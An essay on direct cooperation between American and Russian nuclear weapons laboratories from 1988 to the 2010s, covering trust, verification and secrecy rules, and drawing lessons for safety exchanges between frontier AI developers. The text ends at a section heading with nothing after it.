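# What direct cooperation between US and Russian weapons laboratories suggests for safety exchanges between frontier AI developers

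## The weapons laboratories and their exchanges, 1988 to 2016

From 1988 until the mid-2010s, the scientists who designed nuclear weapons for the United States worked directly with their counterparts in the Soviet Union and then Russia. They measured each other's test explosions, ran physics experiments together, and installed alarms, radiation detectors and computerised inventory systems for Russian plutonium and enriched uranium. The participants called this "lab-to-lab" cooperation. Thousands of specialists took part, according to a 2016 memo by the Stanford researcher Alla Kassianova for the academic network PONARS Eurasia. The episode now interests some people who study artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable AI models are also rivals with secrets to keep, and an accident at one could hurt the rest.

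### Six laboratories kept apart

A weapons laboratory is a state-funded institute whose scientists design and maintain nuclear weapons, help build them, and take them apart at the end of their lives. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, called this "cradle-to-grave responsibility", although the armed forces hold the finished weapons.

The United States has three such laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Russia's three are VNIIEF in Sarov, which built the first Soviet atomic bomb; VNIITF in Snezhinsk, in the Urals, which is the second design centre; and VNIIA in Moscow. In Soviet times Sarov and Snezhinsk had the code names Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 and appeared on no map. Laboratories competed with others in their own country as well as with those in the rival country. At a banquet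 in Sarov in 1992, Hecker got a laugh by thanking God for Livermore, since everyone needs a competitor, and his hosts felt much the same about Snezhinsk.

Weapons scientists from the two countries hardly ever met during the Cold War. Hecker (2011) explains in *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* that the two sides were in a technological race, and each wanted to stay ahead and avoid being surprised. The Soviet state went further and hid its weapons institutes altogether. In *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of Los Alamos staff published in Los Alamos Science, the physicist Max Fowler, who used explosives to create very strong magnetic fields, recalled seeing the name of a Soviet scientist doing similar work, Alexander Pavlovskii, on abstracts for a conference in 1965. The Soviet authorities did not let Pavlovskii attend that conference or the next one, in 1979. The two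 men finally met in Novosibirsk in 1982. Fowler learned only in 1989 that Pavlovskii came from a secret weapons city and not, as Soviet nuclear scientists then had to claim, from a civilian institute in Moscow.

Moscow was an obstacle to cooperation during the Cold War, but DeVolpi (2012), in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, a letter replying to Hecker, objects that the American weapons laboratories had also "systematically opposed" overtures of this type. Published science still crossed the border. Soviet weapons scientists had been publishing important papers on shock waves since the late 1950s, and their American counterparts read and cited them, so each side had a fair idea of the other's quality long before they met.

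### What the Soviet collapse put at risk

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, American officials, who had worried for forty years about the weapons the Soviet government controlled, began to worry that its successors might not control them. *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen, 2020), an interview with Hecker, records the shorthand of the time, "loose nukes", which covered loose nuclear material, loose people and loose exports of their knowledge.

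The warheads were in the least bad state. Tens of thousands of them were now spread over four countries (Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus). They had serial numbers and guards, although the guards often went unpaid and their guns were not always loaded. Russia also had to bring home and dismantle more warheads than any country had ever handled. Hecker thought dismantlement was the most dangerous stage in a weapon's life and was almost certain there would be an accident.

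The uranium and plutonium outside the warheads worried him more. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, put Soviet production at up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium, much of it held outside weapons at some 80 to 100 sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 of plutonium, so the total was enough for roughly 48,000 uranium bombs and 25,000 plutonium bombs. Soviet security had relied on closed cities, KGB surveillance and severe punishment, all of which weakened along with the state. Records could not make up for this, because the Soviet Union had never made a complete physical count of the material. Some plant managers may even have kept material off the books to use in months when they would otherwise miss their production quota.

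In one of the thefts that followed, an employee of the Luch research association in Russia stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 20 to 25 small amounts between May and September 1992. GAO found no direct evidence of a black market connecting thieves with anyone able to build a bomb. But it also noted that the known cases had been discovered by chance, which means others may have gone undetected.

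The Soviet nuclear complex employed about a million people. Those in the closed cities had lived rather well, but some now went three to six months without wages and bought their food on credit. President George H. W. Bush feared a "brain drain" of bomb designers to countries such as Iran and Iraq. That fear did more than any other to make the US government act, but the scientists stayed. Hecker, who had never thought the danger was large, attributed this to their patriotism.

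Finally, Soviet defence institutes were already trying to sell their technology three years before the collapse. At a trade conference they held in Helsinki in 1988, Hugh Casey of Los Alamos watched them market highly specialised equipment for fusion research and could not imagine who would buy it. The weapons centres had sent nobody, and the only buyer Casey's account mentions was American. Microwave generators that had interested the visitors in Helsinki ended up at Los Alamos after the collapse. Still, an institute that could not pay its staff had good reason to look for other customers.

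Congress responded in November 1991 with the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and later known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. It set aside $400 million of the Defense Department's budget to help the Soviet Union, and soon its successor states, transport, store and destroy weapons. The programme paid for filling in missile silos and for armoured blankets to cover warheads in transit, and it helped return the warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to Russia. Itynitially made little progress on the loose uranium and plutonium. The Russian atomic ministry insisted that it had the problem under control, and it refused to let the programme's experts into the important sites until January 1995.

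### From the first joint test to the halt

Weapons scientists from the two countries already knew each other when the Soviet Union collapsed, because of a dispute over a treaty. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to check each other's figures, and the treaty stayed unratified. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 ended the deadlock. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's first minister of atomic energy, led the Soviet scientists.

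In August 1990 the scientific head of VNIITF, Evgeny Avrorin, arranged for four Americans to spend two days in Chelyabinsk-70. That October a US delegation came to Moscow to discuss measuring equipment, and Mikhailov surprised its members by inviting them to Arzamas-16. The hosts in both cities had proposals for joint research ready, but the US government had none. The National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, demanded a plan for any future visits, and Los Alamos drew one up in December 1990. The Gulf War then took up everyone's attention, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months.

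The opening for cooperation came at a retreat in Leesburg, Virginia, on 16 December 1991, nine days before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. James Watkins, the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the American laboratories, asked their directors what could be done to keep Soviet weapons scientists at home. Hecker replied that the heads of the Soviet institutes would surely have ideas and proposed going to ask them. Watkins suggested that he do so.

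The visits took place within two months. *Lab-to-Lab*, an archive at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, records the dates. The directors of VNIIEF and VNIITF, Vladimir Belugin and Vladimir Nechai, toured Livermore on 10 and 11 February 1992 and Los Alamos from 12 to 14 February. Hecker and his Livermore colleague John Nuckolls landed in Sarov on 23 February and went on to Snezhinsk on 27 February. There the four laboratories drafted a list of joint projects, from basic physics to the safety of warheads and the prevention of their unauthorised use. According to Hecker (2017), the scientists heard that National Security Council staff had declared that the list did not exist and thrown it in the waste-paper basket. Watkins approved only the fundamental science.

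So the laboratories began with science, though they eventually worked on nearly everything in the document that was not supposed to exist. Los Alamos and VNIIEF signed their first contracts in October 1992 and carried out their first joint experiment, at Sarov, in September 1993. More sensitive subjects followed in 1994. That June Hecker signed contracts for the protection, control and accounting of nuclear material (MPC&A), and in December the two governments concluded an agreement, known as WSSX, on exchanges about warhead safety and security. After both countries signed the test ban treaty of 1996, President Clinton also let the laboratories discuss how to keep an arsenal reliable without testing it.

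It was odd for either country to permit these exchanges. Bunn (2016), in a review of *Doomed to Cooperate*, points out that the Soviet security system had existed mainly to keep American spies out, and that its managers now had to believe that Americans inside the fence could help.

Cooperation began to decline after 2000, as paperwork grew, the Russian security services restricted access and Russia's nuclear complex recovered financially. The warhead agreement expired in 2005 because Russia chose not to extend it. In June 2013 Russia declined to renew the agreement that gave Nunn-Lugar projects their legal basis. Cooperation broke down in 2014 with the conflict in Ukraine. The United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, Russia cut off cooperation on nuclear security, and at the end of the year a ceremony outside Sarov marked the end of the joint work on nuclear material. In 2016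 Russia suspended or ended three more arrangements. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, judged the practical effect negligible because so little cooperation remained.

Meanwhile, the scientists had been writing a history of their exchanges. They held a conference in Sarov for the twentieth anniversary of the first visits, and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists* lists the scientific directors of all three Russian weapons laboratories among about 100 participants. Hecker and two former Russian directors, Avrorin and Rady Ilkaev, planned a single book in two languages. Early in 2015 the Russians told him that this was no longer possible because of the political crisis, and the project split into an American book and a Russian one.

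### Lab-to-lab cooperation and safety exchanges

Lab-to-lab cooperation means joint work that the laboratories' own scientists arrange and carry out with their governments' approval. Kassianova stresses how much of the work grew from the bottom up, but also writes that nobody could have acted without explicit authorisation in a field so close to national security.

Government-to-government assistance, which included most of Nunn-Lugar, differed from the lab-to-lab programme in who planned the work and who did it. Ministries negotiated an agreement that fixed the budget, the types of facility and the American right to audit, and the programme bought American goods wherever feasible. In the lab-to-lab programme, an American laboratory signed a contract with a Russian one and could buy Russian equipment if that suited the job. The two programmes overlapped in funding and management. Nunn-Lugar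 funds supplied $15 million for lab-to-lab security work in 1995, and the Department of Energy managed both programmes from 1996.

Treaty inspection is different because an inspector checks whether the other side is keeping its word. In 1992, once the test treaty was in force, a team from Moscow measured an American explosion called Junction to check compliance. The team used a technique that scientists from both countries had tried out together in 1988.

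Unofficial dialogue, in which experts speak for themselves, needs much less permission, though private experts cannot grant access to a plutonium store. Hecker later took part in Stanford's Five-Nation Project, which brought together scientists and current and former officials from India, Pakistan, China, Russia and the United States to discuss nuclear dangers in South Asia. Such dialogue can also include technical work. The CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Christopher Paine* (2026) describes verification experiments that non-governmental groups conducted with Soviet scientists, and that opened a channel for early talks on a deal over highly enriched uranium.

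The counterpart in AI is the safety exchange, in which the technical staff of two frontier AI developers work directly with each other to share safety methods, findings, incident reports or access to models. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly distinguishes direct collaboration from work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funds safety research and passes some information between its members. Felstead argues that direct relationships allow deeper collaboration and hands-on exchange of expertise. His examples include testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour and disclosing accidents and near misses.

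Felstead also counts setting technical standards and agreeing to pause development as forms of collaboration. Neither is a safety exchange in the sense above. A standards body writes down what every company ought to do, and a company can comply without its engineers meeting a rival's. An agreed pause limits what the parties build, and they could keep to it without telling each other anything about how to make a model safe. Competition authorities may also treat a pause as a restriction of output. Arms limits and safety work were similarly separate in the nuclear case. The START treaties limited how many weapons each country could deploy, while the laboratories worked on keeping weapons and material safe.

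*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, describes a 2024 study by Ding of American attempts, including failed ones, to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides needed close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each risked exposing something sensitive. The study concerns states, whereas frontier AI developers are companies that compete for customers and staff as well as for technical leadership. Which features of the laboratories' cooperation could serve safety exchanges between these companies?

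## Trust between scientists of rival laboratories

Ding finds that rivals need a high degree of trust to share complex safety technology, but "trust" is a loose term. Here it means willingness to rely on a counterpart who could cause harm. Vladimir Belugin, the director of VNIIEF, took that kind of risk in June 1994, when he signed the first contracts with Los Alamos on protecting nuclear material. Steve Younger, who had organised the first joint physics experiments for Los Alamos, recalled in the Los Alamos Science round table that Belugin picked up his pen, paused and looked over at Hecker. As Younger saw it, Belugin was risking his career, his family's reputation and his children's education, and he remembered what had happened to people when Khrushchev's political thaw ended.

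Trust is easily confused with verification, shared interest and friendship, which often accompany it. Verification reduces the need for trust, because a country that can measure what its rival is doing relies less on the rival's word. A shared interest gives the rival a reason to behave well, but the rival may have other interests too. People can also be friends without trusting each other. Max Fowler and Alexander Pavlovskii, the magnetic-field specialists, became good friends at conferences while, by Fowler's account, each was trying to get information out of the other.

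Trust in a person also differs from trust in an institution. Someone can trust a colleague at a rival laboratory while distrusting the laboratory or the ministry above it. Institutional trust is the expectation that an organisation will keep its commitments whoever runs it. When Younger's team arrived in Sarov in June 1992, Belugin said he was tired of visiting Americans who made promises and delivered nothing, and warned that this visit could be their last. Yet a month earlier, Pavlovskii had singled out Younger as the American he wanted to deal with.

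### The Joint Verification Experiment

The 1988 experiment was meant to settle how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Each superpower estimated the yields of the other's tests from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away, and each accused the other of cheating. About 160 accusations were on file in Geneva.

President Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a second hole close to the nuclear device, and the speed at which the shock wave travels along the cable gives the yield. The method is accurate, but it brings foreigners onto the test site. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods. Don Eilers of Los Alamos recalled that the two delegations in Geneva basically looked at one another across the table for a year and a half. In December 1987, the foreign ministers agreed to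 let both sides measure one explosion at each country's test site.

The scientists then spent months preparing together. To turn a shock speed into a yield, they had to know how the local rock behaves under shock, so both sides measured rock samples and built models from the results. John Shaner of Los Alamos and Vadim Simonenko of VNIITF had worried that their models would differ too much for the two countries to agree on a result. In July 1988 they compared their first measurements and were relieved that the measurements matched. The two teams' calculated yields for each explosion also agreed.

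An outside estimate came very close to the on-site figures. Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* uses seismic waves alone to put the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, with an uncertainty factor of 1.28 (roughly 88 to 145 kilotons). The paper concludes that this result supports earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty. Michael Krepon, an arms-control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Doomed to Cooperate with the Nuclear Competition* (2018) that the American accusations had rested on unsupported assumptions about the geology of the Soviet test sites, which the experiment corrected.

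All this improved verification, as officially intended. According to a 1988 White House statement in the Reagan Library, the aim was to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX. The participants also came to value the contact with each other. Mikhailov thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and he told Eilers that being able to put faces to them now made a big difference.

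Evgeny Avrorin of VNIITF gives an example of such trust in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), which collects Russian and American recollections. During a joint experiment to measure the yield of a nuclear device, the Soviet side feared that the measuring cables would pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed something about the device. It could hardly explain this concern without hinting at what the signals might reveal. The Soviet specialists eventually raised the problem. The yield measurement did not need the high-frequency part of the signal, so a filter could remove it. Avrorin considered mutual trust the most important result of the experiment, while his colleague Rodion Voznyuk saw the experiment as a one-off whose importance would fade.

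### Generators from Sarov, instruments from Los Alamos

Simonenko told Hecker in Nevada that the two countries should follow up with joint science experiments. In June 1989, Pavlovskii sent Fowler a written proposal for joint work on very strong magnetic fields, but Fowler had no way to answer it. When the laboratories finally got permission for joint work in 1992, they started with that subject.

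The work was in pulsed power, the release of a great deal of energy in a very short time. In the generators that Pavlovskii and his colleague Vladimir Chernyshev designed, explosives squeeze a magnetic field into a smaller space, which makes it far stronger or drives an enormous electric current. *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, Hecker's article for CISAC, Stanford's security-studies centre, explains that the Russians were better at designing generators and the Americans at instruments and diagnostics, so together they could measure things that neither had managed to measure alone.

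For the first experiment, at Sarov in September 1993, the Americans fitted their diagnostics to a ten-foot-tall generator. *25th Anniversary of the Joint US-Russian Disk EMG Experiment* reports that part of the transmission line broke down, but the generator still delivered 20 million amperes, more than any stationary laboratory machine could then produce, and drove a metal liner to 25 kilometres a second. A few weeks later, eight Russians came to Los Alamos for a second series, the first time Russians had worked on a joint experiment behind the laboratory's fence. The teams used a Russian generator, which had arrived by FedEx, and American explosives to measure the magnetic field at which a high-temperature superconductor stops superconducting.

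The laboratories went on to run more than 25 joint campaigns in pulsed power, which had produced over 400 publications and presentations by 2013. They also began working together on computing. The American laboratories had much better machines but were only beginning to divide calculations among several processors, which VNIIEF had learned to do in the 1970s because it had only weak ones. In 1998 Hecker and the Russian metallurgist Lidia Timofeeva took up a forty-year-old disagreement about plutonium. Their joint work confirmed the Russian finding that adding gallium preserves one of the metal's high-temperature forms at room temperature without making it truly stable.

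### The safety symposia of 1993 and 1994

During a visit to Los Alamos in December 1992, Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF suggested that the two sides consult each other on how to dismantle warheads safely. Paul White of Los Alamos reported this to Washington and got no answer. In April 1993 David Nokes of Sandia proposed workshops on the general science of safety, with nothing specific to weapons. According to Nokes, a few officials in Washington were willing to approve the idea and none would reject it.

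Six Americans went to Ekaterinburg in July 1993 to plan the workshops. About thirty Russians led by Avrorin met them at the top of the stairs with a cry of "Colleagues!" CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* records that one of the Russians asked White what you do when you can no longer count on people to obey the rules. Such an admission is better evidence of trust than a banquet toast, because the listener could use it against the speaker. Admissions like this did not come easily elsewhere. In February 1992 Hecker asked his hosts how they would check within a few hours that all their plutonium was still there, and got what he called "stony silence". Belugin conceded that theft by insiders was a problem only in June 1994, after Hecker pressed him on how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox.

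The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Symposia* describes the four meetings that followed. More than 170 people met in Snezhinsk for five days in October 1993 to discuss how to assess risk and how equipment behaves in abnormal conditions such as accidents. Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians then met in Albuquerque to discuss transport and accident-resistant containers. Early in 1994 VNIIEF hosted a symposium on hazardous materials, and in March Livermore hosted the last one, on the safety of high explosives. The participants set their own limits on what they discussed and excluded sensitive subjects.

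Both governments regarded the symposia as a stopgap while they considered a formal agreement. Voznyuk thought the symposia had mattered mainly because they let Russian security officers see that scientists could talk without breaking the rules. White noticed a similar effect in Washington. The scientists' trust in each other did not reassure officials who had never met the Russians, but four symposia without a leak gave those officials some evidence that the exchanges were secure. Formal negotiations began in February 1994 and took only three short rounds to produce the text of WSSX, the warhead safety agreement.

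### Did science come before security?

In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of *Doomed to Cooperate*, Hecker argues from this history that scientists from hostile countries in general already have a common language, because science depends on exposing results to criticism. When they do research together, he argues, each side learns how good the other is and whether it keeps its promises. The trust they earn this way lets them move on to sensitive subjects. Hecker calls the step from science to security "a natural evolution", since weapons scientists had always practised both.

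Nearly all the evidence for this comes from people who took part and are proud of it. Krepon describes *Doomed to Cooperate* as first-person reminiscences, and everybody at the 1996 round table worked for Los Alamos. Memories also change over time. In 1996 Hecker said the conversation about joint science experiments was with Simonenko, in the mess hall at the test site. In Phippen's 2020 interview, it takes place in a steakhouse after the explosion, with a Russian Hecker does not name. The dates of contracts and meetings are more reliable.

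The scientists certainly had a common language. Shaner said that meeting the Russians in the 1980s was like meeting old colleagues. But by then the two sides had been reading each other's papers for decades, and this had not led to cooperation. Joe Pilat, the most sceptical participant in the Los Alamos round table, warned against "reading the future back into the past". He believed that until the Soviet collapse the scientists were working within a limited government agenda, or at its margins.

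The scientists could judge each other's competence from a distance, so joint work mainly revealed good faith. In the early 1980s Los Alamos spent almost $300,000 copying one of Pavlovskii's generators from his publications. When Pavlovskii questioned Fowler at a conference talk in 1983, Fowler admitted that they had copied it to see whether it worked as well as Pavlovskii said. It did better in one respect and worse in another. Pavlovskii later asked why they had not simply ordered one. But Yuri Trutnev, the deputy chief scientist at Sarov, could not learn from such copying whether the Americans would buy up Russian technology and walk away. He raised that worry with Younger at a banquet in March 1993, and they agreed to complete each small contract before starting a larger one.

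The laboratories needed less trust to cooperate because each regarded the other as equally competent and so had less to lose, an effect that Hecker's argument does not bring out. After his first visit, Hecker reported that the Russians knew as much about nuclear weapons as the Americans did, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. The laboratories therefore had to guard their national security secrets but did not need to worry about giving away scientific knowledge. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF similarly said that early contacts had reassured her institute that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs.

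The order of events in the work on nuclear material fits Hecker's account well. In the spring of 1994 Younger called Ilkaev, whom he knew through physics work, and asked whether a joint programme was possible. Ilkaev got Moscow's approval after a weekend of telephone calls, and the directors signed contracts about six weeks later. Even here, scientific work was not the only cause. Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos, who planned the programme, had spent almost two years discussing a storage site for nuclear material with Ilkaev and two of his colleagues, as part of the stalled Nunn-Lugar effort.

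The account fits warhead safety less well. The planning meeting in Ekaterinburg was in July 1993, two months before the first joint physics experiment, and the Joint Verification Experiment, where many of these people had met, was a security project from the start. According to Ilkaev himself, the first years went mainly into weapons safety, including containers for moving warheads and nuclear material, and success in so sensitive an area showed that the two sides would do equally well in other fields of science. Washington's rules also shaped the sequence, since in 1992 Watkins had approved only scientific cooperation.

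The same people took part in successive projects, whatever the subject. Avrorin took part in the 1988 experiment, opened Chelyabinsk-70 to Americans in 1990 and led the Russian side at Ekaterinburg. White went from the Geneva test talks to the directors' visits, then to the symposia and the WSSX negotiations. One would expect this overlap if trust carried over from one project to the next, but also to some extent because so few people in either country knew the work. White's own explanation is that trust "grew out of repeated encounters", which fits the dates better than a rule that science must come first. Basic physics suited such encounters because it was unclassified and gave quick results, but designing a shipping container suited them too.

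### Need, money and emergency

Plenty of evidence supports a less flattering explanation, that the Russians were broke and both countries were frightened. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, said his institute was at first motivated by "curiosity and materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts helped greatly. In August 1993 Belugin told Younger that VNIIEF was not receiving regular salaries and would have to do something else if America did not help. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had made Russian weapons scientists keen to compare safety practices with foreigners, and they now had thousands of ageing warheads to dismantle.

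Money does not explain the timing, however. Pavlovskii made his offer two and a half years before the Soviet collapse. According to Hugh Casey of Los Alamos, food shortages and missed pay cheques had begun by then, but financial ruin was still some way off. Barmakov says his institute's interest shifted towards scientific and technical problems as its finances improved. Dolotenko (2010) writes in *International Collaboration in Ultra-High Magnetic Field Investigations* that his laboratory at VNIIEF joined international work more because of its field of research than because of Gorbachev's reforms.

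In February 1992 Hecker urged Belugin and Trutnev to apply to the International Science and Technology Center, through which the United States, the European Union and Japan planned to pay weapons scientists for civilian research. The two Russians were extremely negative. They said they did not mind sharing sensitive matters with their old enemies at Los Alamos, but would not want to share them with a wider international group. They changed their minds once the centre began paying out money in 1994, and by 1996 Russian weapons institutes had perhaps a quarter to a third of its roughly $84 million.

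The Nunn-Lugar programme is a rough comparison, because it addressed the same emergency with far more money. Its work on nuclear material was still stalled when the laboratories started theirs with $2 million. White attributed the difference largely to personal friendship and trust, but the laboratories were also freer to spend their money in Russia. Need and fear explain why both countries wanted a deal, and trust helps explain why the Russians made it so quickly with these particular Americans.

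### What personal trust could not do

The cooperation survived the death of one of its founders, Pavlovskii, in February 1993, days before an American team was due in Sarov. The Americans rescheduled the trip within weeks, and their hosts took them straight to his grave. By then the laboratories had signed contracts, and Younger gained a new ally in Trutnev at their dinner on that visit.

Friendships between scientists did not help when other Americans let the Russians down. After a meeting between Mikhailov and Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy, the Russians expected to get modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer, which remained a sore point for years. Roger Hagengruber, the Sandia vice-president who had paid for the laboratory's first exchanges, told his staff to always keep their word. He later said that broken commitments to the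 Russians, and companies and former officials who exploited the programmes for profit, had encouraged Russia's security service to take a harder line.

After the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, the two governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists. Hecker wrote in his epilogue that a "reservoir" of good will remained. Both governments had sent delegations to Nevada in 2013 for the 25th anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment, but neither said anything on the 30th, in 2018. That September, the Snezhinsk veterans of the experiment wrote to Hecker. They asked him to pass on their congratulations to the American participants, and said they were telling younger colleagues about the cooperation in the hope that it would resume. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* reproduces part of the letter.

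## Sharing know-how while keeping secrets

Scientists at Los Alamos and their Russian colleagues in Sarov could not legally tell each other how their countries' warheads work. But much of a warhead's safety depends on its design, so sharing safety methods can reveal secrets. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, uses this difficulty to explain why the United States has helped some rivals secure their nuclear weapons and refused to help others.

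### Seatbelts and automatic braking

A country is safer if nobody can steal its rival's weapons or fire them without orders. In the 1990s that applied to China's weapons as much as Russia's, so self-interest only partly explains the outcome. Ding argues that the outcome also depends on how complex the safety technology is.

A country can help a rival build a simple device by sharing only the idea. The basic permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, was simple enough to share this way. Once engineers know that a rival puts locks on its weapons, and why, they can design their own. The country that had the idea first can therefore help without revealing anything about its own warheads or needing access to its rival's.

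Complex devices are closely tied to the weapon's design, so it is hard to explain one without discussing the weapon itself. They also depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer who has spent years on such a system knows which faults turn up in testing and which shortcuts fail.

Ding compares the two kinds of technology to seatbelts and automatic braking. A carmaker can copy a seatbelt after looking at one. Automatic braking has to work with a particular car's sensors, software and brakes, so a firm helping a competitor install it would have to learn a good deal about the competitor's car and would probably reveal much about its own.

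Nuclear rivals have stronger reasons than carmakers to avoid close contact. The country giving help may reveal its own designs or improve weapons aimed at it. The country receiving help may suspect that the device contains a hidden switch that the giver could use to disable the recipient's weapons in a crisis, and may fear that its own questions will expose weaknesses. Sharing a complex device therefore requires contact that both rivals consider dangerous.

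Ding argues that long technical contact has to come first. Specialists who have already worked together on less sensitive subjects know roughly what the other side knows and what it won't discuss. In Hecker's round table on the warhead agreement, Alexei Sokovishin of VNIIA said one of the main achievements was that "we learned not to be afraid to cooperate in sensitive areas".

### Two transfers and two refusals

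Ding used interviews and archives to compare four cases. In the first, the United States shared basic PALs with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. Weapons scientists from the two countries rarely met in those years. This fits the theory, because sharing a simple lock did not require them to meet.

The United States considered sharing complex devices with China from 1990 to 1999 and with Pakistan from 1998 to 2003, but withheld them in both cases. Pakistan had reason to want help because it had just tested nuclear weapons for the first time, though the suspicion that an American device might contain a hidden switch counted against accepting one. In Ding's account, neither country had Russia's record of technical contact with the American laboratories.

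The Chinese case is more complicated, because weapons scientists from the United States and China had met long before. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a dinner in Washington in January 1979 at which Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, told a Chinese physicist that his interest was defence science. Agnew did not know that the man, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on the Chinese bomb. Agnew later became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, where he walked through the tunnels. But he went as a private citizen, and the official visits of those years dealt mostly with basic physics and energy. If Ding is right, such contacts are not enough to prepare for cooperation without sustained work on a shared weapons problem.

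The United States did share complex technology for warhead security with Russia, under the WSSX agreement of December 1994. The agreement came six years after the Joint Verification Experiment, and by then the laboratories had held four symposia on safety. Even so, they moved slowly on the most sensitive subject, the safety of dismantlement. Rady Ilkaev had raised it in 1992, but the first formal exchange to deal with it directly was a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, and the laboratories never held another.

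That workshop was a good example of what they could gain. John Ruminer of Los Alamos, who led the American delegation, said that most of his team were weapons engineers who had never met their Russian counterparts. A Livermore team explained how it handled one awkward step in dismantling old warheads, and the Russian specialists said the Americans had given them a gift. Ruminer left convinced that the Russian procedures were as rigorous as his own, down to the paperwork.

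### Rules for sensitive conversations

WSSX came into force in June 1995. Its text, the U.S. and Russian governments' *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), covers three subjects. The first is safety and security during dismantlement. The second is the protection of warheads "through external means", which in practice included containers, railway cars and storage sites. The third is a joint review of publicly available information on warhead design, with recommendations on what countries should publish in future. On the third subject, the two rivals shared an interest in keeping secrets from everyone else.

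A coordinating group drafted the programme of exchanges, and a steering committee of officials from the energy and defence departments of both countries had to approve it. Both bodies decided by consensus, so any one of the four departments could block a topic. Below them were three working groups, each with an American and a Russian chair. Los Alamos and VNIIEF led the work on dismantlement, Sandia and VNIIA on external protection, and Livermore and VNIITF on emergency response and the handling of sensitive information.

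The agreement allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information, but each could mark some of it as sensitive. The other side then had to protect that information, limit how many people saw it, and ask permission before passing it to anyone else. These duties continued even if the agreement ended. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF described three resulting categories of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could exchange, and what they could tell the whole world. Most WSSX work was in the second category, and she thought the procedures for handling it were an achievement in themselves.

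Officials approved topics in advance. Jerry Freedman, a Sandia engineer who had moved to a government post in Washington, recalled how hard it was to describe projects in ways that wary officials on both sides would accept. In June 1996 the two governments widened the range of permitted science with the Moscow Protocol. Under its rules, topics had to be unclassified, avoid direct applications to warheads and benefit both countries (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2023). Officials also limited what individual speakers could say. When Sandia invited Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapons designer at VNIIA, to lecture in Albuquerque, the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, told him that he could explain broad approaches but should not go into detail.

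Much of the agenda concerned dangers from outside the warhead. The workshops covered lightning, insider threats and accident response. After the Cerro Grande fire threatened Los Alamos in 2000, the laboratory organised seminars on protecting nuclear facilities from fire. Russian engineers could learn a lot from these sessions without hearing anything about the weapons themselves.

When a conversation came closer to a secret, the scientists could use negative guidance, which means telling a partner that an approach will not work without revealing their own. Suppose a Russian engineer describes a plan for a sensor, and an American knows from experience that sensors of that type give false alarms. The American can warn him against it and let him find an alternative. This may save the Russian laboratory years of work without disclosing the American design. The method still reveals a little, because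 every "no" rules out one possibility, and a partner who asks enough questions can work out much of the answer. A sudden refusal to comment is informative too. Negative guidance is safest when someone has decided beforehand which questions the experts may discuss.

The limits became harder to keep after the governments renewed WSSX in 2000. They added warhead dismantlement to the scope in what Paul White of Los Alamos called a "deliberately ambiguous statement", which allowed dozens of projects on how one country might show the other that it had dismantled a warhead. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF said it was difficult to stay at a conceptual level in such areas because the work eventually required specifics. The Russian authorities refused a proposal for computer modelling of dismantlement. Several participants on both sides believed that the loss of focus contributed to the agreement's lapse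 in 2005.

### Two answers to the hidden switch

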